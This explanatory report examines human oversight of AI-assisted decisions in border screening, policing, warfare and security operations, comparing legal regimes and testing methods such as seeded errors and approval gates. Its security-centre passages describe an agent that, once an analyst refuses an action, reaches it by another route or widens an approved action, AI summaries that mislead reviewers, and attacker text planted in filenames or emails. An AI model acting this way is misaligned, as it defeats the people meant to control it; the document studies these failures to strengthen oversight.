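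Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place. They must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, and have someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system check that assessment. They must then monitor the system, train the people who operate it, and give people affected by it a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it.

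These practices have some large exceptions. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow them, and small pilot programmes are mostly exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB and normally publish a summary. But the same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and so has a reason to grant waivers freely.

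OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that follows only human-written rules, so much of the Automated Targeting System, as DHS described it in 2017, might fall outside it. The memorandum doesn't bind local police, so it would not have covered Fargo's search for Lipps. A traveller generally can't sue to enforce it, and a later administration can replace it, as the current one replaced a 2024 version. A newer memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers the accuracy and political neutrality of the language models that agencies buy.

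Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision significantly affects someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them challenge it and ask for a person to intervene. Police have similar rules but can withhold these safeguards to protect, for example, an investigation or national security. If they do, someone must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

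The Act doesn't define meaningful human involvement, but anyone assessing it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. In its guidance, the British data protection regulator has asked whether reviewers weigh the recommendation against other evidence and have the authority and competence to reject it. An officer who approves a flag in 20 seconds without opening the records would probably fail this test. Failing it doesn't usually make the decision unlawful, but it means the person gets the extra safeguards.

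British judges have also refused to accept a human check as sufficient on its own. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition in public places. The force pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the judges replied that people also make mistakes in recognising faces. They found that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, and that the supplier's commercial secrecy did not excuse this failure.

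### One traveller under each set of rules

In the case of the traveller who missed her father's funeral, the reviewer had one minute and saw only a high score. The score was high because her file had been mixed up with a smuggler's. The table shows what each set of rules would have required the agency to do.

| Rules | Before using the system | When it flags her | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Assess the effect on rights; assign trained staff with authority | Make sure the reviewer can interpret and override the score | Explain the system's role, unless an exception applies |
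| *Ligue des droits humains*, if the flag came from passenger data | Fix the screening criteria in advance | Review her case against clear and objective criteria | Tell her enough to decide whether to sue |
| GDPR, if this was an entry check | Find a legal basis for any solely automated decision | Let a person decide, or provide safeguards | If the decision was automated, explain how her data produced the score |
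| OMB memorandum | Test the system, assess its impact and get the assessment reviewed | Use a trained operator with suitable oversight | Offer human review and an appeal, when appropriate |
| British data protection law | Decide whether human involvement will be meaningful | Involve a person meaningfully, or provide safeguards | If the decision was automated, let her contest it, unless an exemption applies |

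The passenger data judgment offers the best chance of catching the mistake in time. An obvious criterion for reviewing a match is whether the record belongs to the traveller. The reviewer could compare the passport number or place of birth in the two files, perhaps within the minute she has, and see that they describe different people. Under the American rules, the agency might have found the problem earlier by testing the system on real records, since about one file in 1,000 mixed up two people. But a test on 500 files has only about a 39% chance of including such an error.

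The AI Act would have given the reviewer the authority to reject the score, but not necessarily the evidence to do so. Deployers must ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative, but a smuggler's record can meet both requirements even if it belongs to someone other than the traveller. Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, which would help the traveller get her file corrected, but none of the rights in the last column would have got her to the funeral.

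### Are the duties too vague or too heavy?

One criticism is that these duties are too vague to enforce. To punish an agency for 20-second reviews, a regulator would have to show how much time was "appropriate and proportionate", and the agency could always reply that its reviewers are experienced.

Official guidance hasn't yet filled this gap. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and leave the requirements for such systems, including human oversight, to later guidelines. Technical standards could supply more detail, but outside organisations are drafting them, and the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to make their work more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification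 of high-risk AI systems* reports that the arrangements for enforcing the high-risk rules aren't in place across the EU.

Some vagueness is sensible, because no single number of minutes would suit both disconnecting a laptop and making an arrest. Regulators could set a method instead, such as requiring each agency to test its reviewers with planted errors and justify the result. The Court took a similar approach in the passenger data case, where it required objective review criteria but left each country to write them.

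Other critics argue that the duties burden useful tools. A small police force might give up a tool for assessing domestic-violence risk because it lacks the resources for the paperwork, and its officers would go back to relying on their own judgment. A ban on self-learning systems could also leave border police with old criteria after smugglers have changed their routes. The delay to December 2027 addressed some of these concerns, but people assessed before then have weaker protection.

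Human review can take fairly little staff time when software has already narrowed the cases. If German officials had spent ten minutes on each of their 247,042 passenger matches in 2025, the work would have taken about 41,000 hours, or a year's work for about 27 people, in a system that screened almost 177 million passengers. A second independent check of every match would have required another 27 people. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) argues that oversight should cost a little at first and save much more later. That seems plausible here, because officials rejected more than 146,000 matches that could otherwise have led to pointless police checks.

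The cost of compliance is much harder to justify if an agency spends the money on documents rather than on checking cases. An agency that doesn't know how much oversight the law requires may protect itself by writing a longer impact assessment while still giving its reviewers one minute per case.

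## What rules govern human judgment in military uses?

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Armed forces must still follow the law of armed conflict, and some governments have added their own policies. Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing rules for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Those rules would not cover most of the software that recommends a target and waits for a person to approve it.

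### What a commander has to know

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, restricts attacks in three main ways. The rule of distinction allows forces to attack fighters and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule on precautions requires forces to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties in detail. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the basic principles also bind them as customary law.

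The duty to verify falls on the people who "plan or decide upon an attack". They can use software to help, but they can't delegate the duty to it. The treaty wasn't written with software that recommends targets in mind, so what a commander needs to know about the software depends on what she has to decide.

To tell a military target from a civilian one, a commander needs to know what the software recognises. It may be good at spotting the shape of a rocket launcher, but a building's status usually depends on what people do inside it. She also needs to know how old the data are and how often the software is wrong in similar terrain and weather. To judge proportionality, she needs to know whether its estimate of civilian deaths includes people indoors or only those a drone can see. The software can't settle whether the expected deaths are excessive, because the law gives no formula for weighing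 lives against military advantage. To take precautions, she needs to know what the software has already checked, and against which database.

Suppose software recommends 100 buildings as targets and is right about 90. The law sets no acceptable error rate, but a 90% average doesn't verify any particular building. If 20 minutes of checking per building would expose eight of the ten mistakes, and the buildings will still be there tomorrow, it is hard to argue that the check isn't feasible. The same check may be impossible when the target is a launcher about to fire.

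An army that adds targets faster than its staff can verify them creates its own shortage of time. Speed sometimes has a military purpose, such as destroying missiles before the enemy can launch them. That is a good reason to hurry the verification of those missiles, but it doesn't justify hurrying the other targets on the list.

Courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available to her at the time. This protects commanders who make honest mistakes. It could also protect a commander whose superiors never told her how unreliable the software was, although the superiors might then be accountable for not telling her.

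### The Pentagon's directive and the Political Declaration

The best-known national policy is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version, which a Pentagon contract still cited in February 2026, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have deliberately left "appropriate" flexible. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, since it can allow automatic missile defences such as Aegis.

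Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces use them. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, normally needs no such review, even if its software finds and ranks the candidates. The directive's other requirements, including realistic testing, cover both kinds of weapon. An annotated text from the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) shows that these requirements extend to guided munitions that can select targets automatically. But the directive may not apply to an intelligence program that sends target lists to many units, because such a program may not be part of any weapon system.

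The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states endorsed, is broader, and its definition of military AI includes decision-support systems. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits, make "context-informed judgments" and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". States should also make sure that their own defence personnel can audit how developers built the systems. The declaration describes the problem of weak human checking better than the directive, but it isn't legally binding and nobody inspects whether states comply.

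### The UN expert group's text

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains elements for a possible agreement but leaves open whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called the outcome "a monumental result" at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

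The report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death without a human operator's intervention. The lawyer Aurel Sari analyses this wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished a group of targets that personnel have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category within which the system chooses its own targets. A system that chooses within a category counts as autonomous even though people set the category.

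The report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier word order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

The December draft said that states should exercise this control by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for instance through machine learning during the operation, and make sure that someone can deactivate it in time. The July 2026 draft added that the weapon's operation should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Mexico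 welcomed most of these terms as a basis for meaningful human control and accountability, according to a United Nations transcript.

Under the December draft, states should also take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Delegations rewrote many passages before September, so this may not be the final wording. Preventing the bias is more demanding than the EU AI Act's aim of keeping reviewers aware of it. However, "should" and "as much as possible" let each state decide how much to do and, like the EU AI Act, the clause doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors people catch.

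The clause also covers too few systems. Automation bias can affect someone supervising an autonomous weapon, but it is a greater danger when a person approves one recommended target after another. The text does not cover most systems used this way.

### One strike under both sets of rules

An army is hunting mobile rocket launchers in a farming district. One in 20 of the vehicles its image-recognition software identifies as launchers is really a lorry carrying irrigation pipes. The army could put the software on an armed drone that circles the district and attacks launchers by itself. Or it could run the same software at headquarters, where a lieutenant looks at each picture for 20 seconds and approves or rejects a missile strike.

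| Rules | The drone attacks by itself | The lieutenant approves each strike |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Commanders must take all feasible precautions before they launch it | The same duties apply, and someone must verify each target as far as feasible |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior review, unless an exception applies, and realistic testing | No senior review; testing if the software is part of a weapon system |
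| UN expert group's text | Applies | Doesn't apply, unless the system can also attack without her |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary training and auditing | Voluntary training and auditing |

If the software identifies 40 vehicles in a week, two of them will be lorries on average, and the drone would attack both if nobody intervened. If the lieutenant notices 30% of the mistakes in her 20 seconds, the drone would still hit an average of 1.4 lorries. With time to compare older footage, she might notice 90%, which would reduce the average to 0.2. Her presence exempts the strike from the stricter rules whether or not she has time to check.

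Governments have reasons to treat the two cases differently. The lieutenant could stop every strike if the software began to fail badly, while the drone's operators might notice the failure only after several attacks. She can also explain what she saw. Rules covering everything that informs a strike would also cover maps and weather forecasts. Governments could avoid that by covering only software that proposes particular people or objects to attack. Such rules would cover Lavender, the Israeli system described earlier, if it works as the officers who used it said.

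Because the definition depends on capability, an army can't avoid it by keeping the headquarters software's automatic mode switched off. The system is still capable of attacking without the lieutenant. Sari thinks the definition might reach further. The experts dropped earlier wording that required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated", and in a modern network the sensor, the analysis software and the weapon can change from one strike to the next. An analysis tool might therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon because it *could* send targets to one. States that have ratified Additional Protocol I might then have to review the tool's legality under Article 36 before using it, as they must for a new weapon. Sari says it isn't clear that the experts intended this.

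The December draft would have limited how many attacks the drone could make by itself. But neither that draft nor Directive 3000.09 limits how many targets software may present to the lieutenant, and neither sets a minimum time for her decision.

### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the United States and China had agreed on this. The statement is not legally binding and has no means of verification, but a public commitment could still make it harder for either country to justify an automatic launch system.

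The principle of human control covers the decision but does not specify how a leader gets the information behind it. AI could combine satellite and radar data, estimate the probability that missiles are coming and suggest responses. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president might have only a few minutes to consider that estimate. The president would formally keep control of the decision even if he had no way to test the warning.

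In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. If software had merged the satellite and radar data into a single score, Petrov might not have seen that they conflicted. But good software could have recognised the sunlight and raised no alarm, so AI might make early warning safer if officers could still see each source separately.

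Earlier American wording went further. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, called for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. "Informing" would plausibly cover early warning. The United States removed the passage from the version it opened for endorsement that November, although its own 2022 nuclear policy contained a similar commitment.

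### When suppliers set limits

Companies that supply AI can also restrict military uses through their contracts. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put the phrase "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military already used, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

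Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough to control such weapons and lacked the judgment of trained troops. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered data into a picture of someone's life. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, but argued that the law and its own commanders should decide what was allowed. It didn't want to depend on a company that might object in the middle of an operation.

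In late February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticising it. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under another law, while it considered the case.

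OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon during this dispute. It accepted all lawful uses, but its contract bars the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, so later policy changes wouldn't loosen the restriction. But the existing policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate" human judgment and doesn't always require a person to approve an attack, so the restriction forbids less than it may seem to.

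A supplier knows more than most commanders about how its model fails, which is a good reason to listen to its warnings. But it usually can't see classified operations, and voters can't remove its managers. A military that dislikes the supplier's terms can buy from a competitor. Anthropic's restriction on weapons set much the same limit as the directive and the UN text. The company supported the use of Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and its terms would have let a lieutenant approve recommended strikes after 20 seconds on each.

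### A treaty or national policy?

Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons grew quickly before the CCW's review conference in November 2026. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) declared that 39 members of the convention and three observer states were ready to negotiate. By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 members, had said they were ready, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Austria told the preparatory meeting that differing national interpretations could undermine the law and that another round of discussion would settle nothing.

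The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty to go beyond existing law. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Existing law protects wounded or surrendering soldiers, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not risk attacking them. It also fears that police forces or criminals would acquire the weapons.

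For other targets, the ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus is a military objective while it carries troops, but it may be full of commuters by the time the weapon strikes. A tank's status is much less likely to change. The experts included a similar restriction in earlier drafts but removed it.

Opponents of new rules on autonomous weapons say existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, that these weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Türkiye joined the consensus on the expert group's report but rejected the report as the basis for a treaty. In its view, a requirement for human judgment doesn't mean constant direct control, and states should not have to share source code or training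 data. The United States has long preferred non-binding principles, national legal reviews and testing, and has argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) supports part of this case, arguing that the principle of distinction limits when and where forces may use autonomous weapons but can't justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

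A defence ministry can test a secret system in detail and change its policy within months, while a treaty takes years. But the same ministry writes the policy, runs the tests and grants the exceptions. Stop Killer Robots also doubts that anyone could reliably test the more complex weapons. A treaty would give outsiders a common standard to cite, though it wouldn't bind states that refused to join.

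The CCW works by consensus, so a few governments can block a proposal that most members support. The November conference agreed to continue the talks but did not firmly commit to regulating the weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement, which left open whether future measures would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to those two countries.

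Even the ICRC's full proposal would do little about the lieutenant's 20 seconds, because it applies only to autonomous weapons. Talks on military AI as a whole could address decision support, but so far they have produced only voluntary principles. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of these principles, but the United States and China did not. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes recent UN discussions as a new forum for these wider questions. Governments could agree there on how to test and record AI-recommended strikes without first settling what counts as an autonomous weapon.

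## What does a reviewer need in order to refuse the system's advice?

The lieutenant who approves missile strikes in 20 seconds has the formal power to reject any of them. She can use that power well only if she knows that the software mistakes lorries for launchers, has time to look again, and can see evidence other than the picture the software selected. She must also believe that her commander will accept a refusal.

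### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which apply to the software together with the people, rules and equipment around it.

The "tracking" condition requires the whole arrangement to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that it would have acted differently if the facts had been different in a morally important way. A good record doesn't prove that an arrangement meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow, because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. In Minab, the American targeting process failed to track a far more important fact, because the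 site was still on the target list years after it had become a school.

The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know how it fails but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. By this standard, nobody is in control of the weapon, even if they all mean well.

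An organisation can't meet the tracing condition just by naming someone as responsible. As Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, that person needs suitable training and a feasible way to act. Kozlovski also objects that the theory doesn't deal adequately with cases in which the reasons, properly weighed, don't favour a single option. For example, it might be equally reasonable to search a traveller with a middling score or to let her go. Software that displays only "search" wouldn't show the officer that letting the traveller go is also a reasonable choice.

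### Five working conditions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns such ideas into questions to ask about a workplace. To monitor a system, people need the right information and the ability to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, and doing so must not take too much effort or cost too much. The framework covers the officer handling one case, the specialist watching for patterns across thousands, and the compliance staff who enforce the rules. A trial on four uses of AI, including hiring and air traffic control, exposed gaps in responsibility but didn't measure whether people caught more errors.

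An earlier analysis, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), adds that the reviewer must be in a fit state to pay attention and must want to do the job properly. It also warns about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work.

Together, these theories imply roughly five conditions that a reviewer in a security agency needs in order to refuse the system's advice. The table applies them to the traveller whose file a data supplier had mixed up with a smuggler's.

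| Condition | What the officer would need |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | To know that about one file in 1,000 mixes up two people |
| Time | Long enough to open the original records |
| Independent evidence | The passport details in both files, as well as the score |
| Authority | A decision to release the traveller that other offices must respect |
| No penalty | A supervisor who judges the refusal by what she knew at the time |

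An officer with full authority to overrule the system may still have good personal reasons not to. Suppose she would get 20 times as much blame for overruling the system and releasing a smuggler as for following it and detaining an innocent person. To minimise her expected blame, she would overrule the system only when she was more than 95% sure that it was wrong. If both mistakes brought equal blame, she would overrule it whenever she was more than 50% sure.

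Penalties can also be less obvious, such as the productivity targets Gaube and colleagues mention, which reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly. A form discourages refusal if an officer can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, notes that oversight depends on whether the institution is willing to accept the consequences of an override, which for a border agency will sometimes include letting a smuggler through.

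Reviewers shouldn't be free to refuse for any reason, though. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes research in which a defendant's race helped to predict when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. The departures were linked to longer sentences for black people. An agency could look for such patterns by asking reviewers for a short reason both when they agree and when they refuse, so that refusing is no harder than agreeing.

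### Evidence the system did not write

A reviewer who reads only the system's explanation is checking whether it is persuasive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote code. They felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would reveal the defects in that particular code.

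Because an AI system's account of its own work can be misleading, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends comparing an AI agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. A reviewer could similarly open at least one record that the system didn't write and that could prove it wrong. For the traveller this would be her passport, for Angela Lipps a bank statement from the day of the crime, and for the lieutenant older footage of the same vehicle.

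The record must also come from a separate source, since a second screen that draws on the same out-of-date database will repeat its mistake. In cybersecurity, the attacker may have written some of the evidence. De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, point out that filenames and email subjects can contain an attacker's text, and that an AI system should treat such text as evidence and never as instructions. An analyst who reads only the AI's summary might not realise that the attacker had influenced it.

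A second AI could help a reviewer find contradictions in a long file, but if it reads the same file it can't supply the missing passport. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models reviewed work that came with a record of how it had been done. When the record was more elaborate, they still caught nearly all the planted errors, but the share of correct work they rejected rose by 21 percentage points. The evidence of each error was always visible to the models, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would find a concealed one.

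### Judging before seeing the assessment

A reviewer can record her own view before seeing the system's assessment, and then make a final decision. Many experiments follow this order, including the aircraft experiments by Horowitz and Kahn. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because it stops the system's answer from becoming the reviewer's starting point and leaves a record for auditors.

That record shows what the advice changed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four possible outcomes when a person's first judgment differs from the advice and one of the two is right. A person who was right can keep her answer or switch to the wrong one, and a person who was wrong can accept the correction or reject it. An agency that saves only final decisions can't tell these outcomes apart. Even if it also saves first judgments, it learns nothing about reliance from cases in which the officer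 and the system agreed from the start.

The evidence that judging first improves decisions is weaker. In an experiment with 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident participants were in their own answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, with an odds ratio of 0.58. That would reduce a 50% chance of adopting the advice to about 37%. The analysis controlled for whether the AI was right, so confidence seems to have made people resist good advice as well as bad.

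This safeguard also takes time, and people can evade it. An officer with one minute per case could enter "unsure" every time to get to the score. The safeguard is probably best suited to serious decisions that can wait, such as adding a building to a target list, and to a random sample of ordinary cases that the agency uses to measure how much its staff depend on the system.

### Two-person approval

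With two-person approval, nothing happens unless both reviewers agree. As with the EU rules on face recognition, the benefit depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. This is more likely if each decides without knowing the other's conclusion and they see different evidence. In Lipps's case, one detective could have compared the faces while another found out where she had been that day.

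A second reviewer can also make the first one careless. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Suppose each reviewer would miss 30% of errors when working alone, but 55% when relying on the other. Even if their mistakes are independent, about 30% of errors will get past both, so the agency pays for a second reviewer without catching more errors.

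Giving both people a veto also increases wrongful refusals. If each independently rejects 5% of sound recommendations, together they reject nearly 10%. That may be justified before a missile strike, but a police force might not accept it when deciding whether to protect a woman from a violent partner. In that case either officer's approval should be enough to provide protection, and both should have to agree before anyone withdraws it.

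### Caps on cases per reviewer

A cap on daily cases directly protects the time reviewers have for each one. If each case needs ten minutes, the ten reviewers in the earlier example could each handle 30 cases a day, or 300 as a team.

The agency must also decide what happens to cases above the cap. If the software acts on them automatically, the cap has reduced human control. If they wait, the queue grows, and if staff drop them, some threats will get through. The agency can hire more reviewers, raise the score that triggers an alert, or use the system for fewer purposes. A cap makes managers choose openly between these options instead of leaving each reviewer to silently work faster.

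Managers can't set the cap from the system's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other. For an agency with 3,000 cases a day and ten minutes per review, the higher review rate would add 48 hours of review a day, almost as much as the whole ten-person team can do.

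The evidence for caps comes mostly from research into workload and fatigue, and there is little direct evidence on what cap would suit a security team. Under a daily cap, a reviewer could still approve 30 cases in ten minutes and spend the rest of her shift on something else. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest watching for review times that fall while approvals stay constant, and also recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. However, staff who know their review times are monitored could leave each file open for ten minutes without reading it.

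### A minimum decision window for lethal force

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that Congress guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The rule would make human involvement the default, so anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify the change.

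ARI bases the number on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers understand a traffic scene and a Canadian report about identifying friends and enemies in combat. It concludes that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding, and that they gain little after about seven. This is reasonable evidence about how quickly people take in a scene, but it doesn't show how long someone needs to discover that a building has become a school.

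The proposal is also hard to reconcile with ARI's own account of the 2003 Patriot accidents. In one of them, the operator had less than ten seconds to act. ARI says an operator with ten seconds or less can't process a recommendation and override it, which would make five seconds too short. ARI defends five seconds as a deliberately conservative minimum that preserves some chance of intervening, and says operators also need training, good information and commanders who encourage them to question the system.

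A legal minimum of five seconds per decision could give an operator time to stop an attack on an obvious ambulance. But it wouldn't give more time to the lieutenant, who already has 20 seconds, or to the Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. At five seconds each, one person could make 720 decisions an hour, so two people could lawfully make the 1,000 an hour that US Army leaders once hoped for from a cell of about 20. The rule could also shorten some reviews if commanders began to treat the minimum as enough.

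A better legal rule for planned strikes could require someone to confirm the date and source of the main records before approving a target, however long that takes. The five-second window would then be a last resort for fast engagements.

### Training with known-wrong cases

Trainers can give reviewers both sound and faulty assessments, then tell them which were faulty. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, practice with a system's errors can make people better at spotting errors when they later use the real system. This is more useful than a lecture on automation bias because officers learn what a mixed-up file looks like.

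The mix of right and wrong assessments in training has to be realistic. A course in which half the assessments were wrong, as half the labels were in the Australian experiment, might teach officers to reject everything. With one error in 1,000 cases, a course would take weeks to show them an error. Trainers could start with many errors, explain each one, and then move to long sessions in which errors are rare.

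Training can cover only the kinds of error that trainers know about. If the developer updates the model, it may start to make errors that reviewers haven't practised spotting. Training also can't compensate for a lack of time or for missing records, such as the passport numbers an officer has learned to compare.

### Approval gates in security operations centres

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks. An approval gate pauses an AI agent at certain points until an analyst approves.

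De La Cruz and colleagues designed such a gate for AI that searches security logs. The AI proposes a search but can't run it. Separate software compares the proposal with approved templates, limits how much data the search can read, and blocks any search that breaks the rules. An analyst must approve sensitive searches, and the software records each step. These searches change nothing on the network, but they can expose private data, run up large bills or produce misleading results.

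An approval gate should leave easily reversible actions to the software, so that the analyst can save her attention for decisions that need judgment. Mitchell and colleagues describe the "approval fatigue" of people who face one request after another and stop reading them. If 198 of an analyst's 200 daily requests are harmless, she will probably approve the other two without reading them.

De La Cruz and colleagues say only that their design is plausible and ready for testing, not that it works in production. They recommend trying it first on past incidents, then in exercises, then in "shadow mode" alongside the real operation, before any limited live use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found "only directional support" for approval gates in general, and no strong evidence.

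*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests checking whether the reviewer receives the evidence, whether her refusal blocks every path to the action, and whether a changed action needs new approval. All three checks matter in a security centre. An analyst might refuse to let an agent disable an employee's account, and the agent might then lock the employee out by changing the password. Or she might approve isolating one laptop, and the agent might then add the department's other 400 laptops to the action.

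The second Patriot accident shows how a human control can fail even when a person operates it. After the first accident, the army ordered crews to keep launchers on standby, so that they couldn't fire until someone took a deliberate step. According to ARI, an officer then ordered launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system attacked automatically. He either didn't know that this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

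### What an override rate can show

Many agencies could easily count how often their staff overrule the system, but a low rate, as with VioGén, can mean either that staff simply obey the system or that the system is good. A high rate is also ambiguous. *Man and machine* reports that judges in several studies often overrode AI recommendations, but that doesn't show they were right.

As before, let *e* be the share of cases in which the system is wrong and *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Let *r* be the share of sound recommendations that they wrongly reject. The override rate is then

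*o* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*r*.

An agency that knows only *o* can't work out the other three. Even if its staff never reject sound advice, an override rate of 2% could mean they catch every error of a system that is wrong 2% of the time, or a fifth of the errors of one that is wrong 10% of the time. A falling override rate can mean that staff are becoming more obedient, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, but it could also mean that the software has improved.

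### The seeded-error test

To find *d*, the agency can insert errors whose correct answers it already knows. Suppose its reviewers catch 35 of 50. The estimate is 70%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.13,

or about 13 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. To halve the margin, the agency would need 200 planted errors.

A team could catch all 50 by rejecting every recommendation it receives, so the agency also has to test it with sound recommendations. Suppose the team wrongly rejects 40 of 2,000, or 2%, and overrules 5% of recommendations in its daily work. The agency can now rearrange the formula to estimate how often the real system is wrong:

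*e* = (*o* − *r*) / (*d* − *r*) = (5 − 2) / (70 − 2) ≈ 4.4%.

In 1,000 real cases, the system would then make about 44 errors. The team would catch 31 of them and miss 13, and it would wrongly reject 19 sound recommendations. Human review would reduce the number of wrong results from 44 to 32, but nearly two in five refusals would be mistakes. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the consequences of a wrongful refusal, which could be a short delay before a strike or a woman left without police protection.

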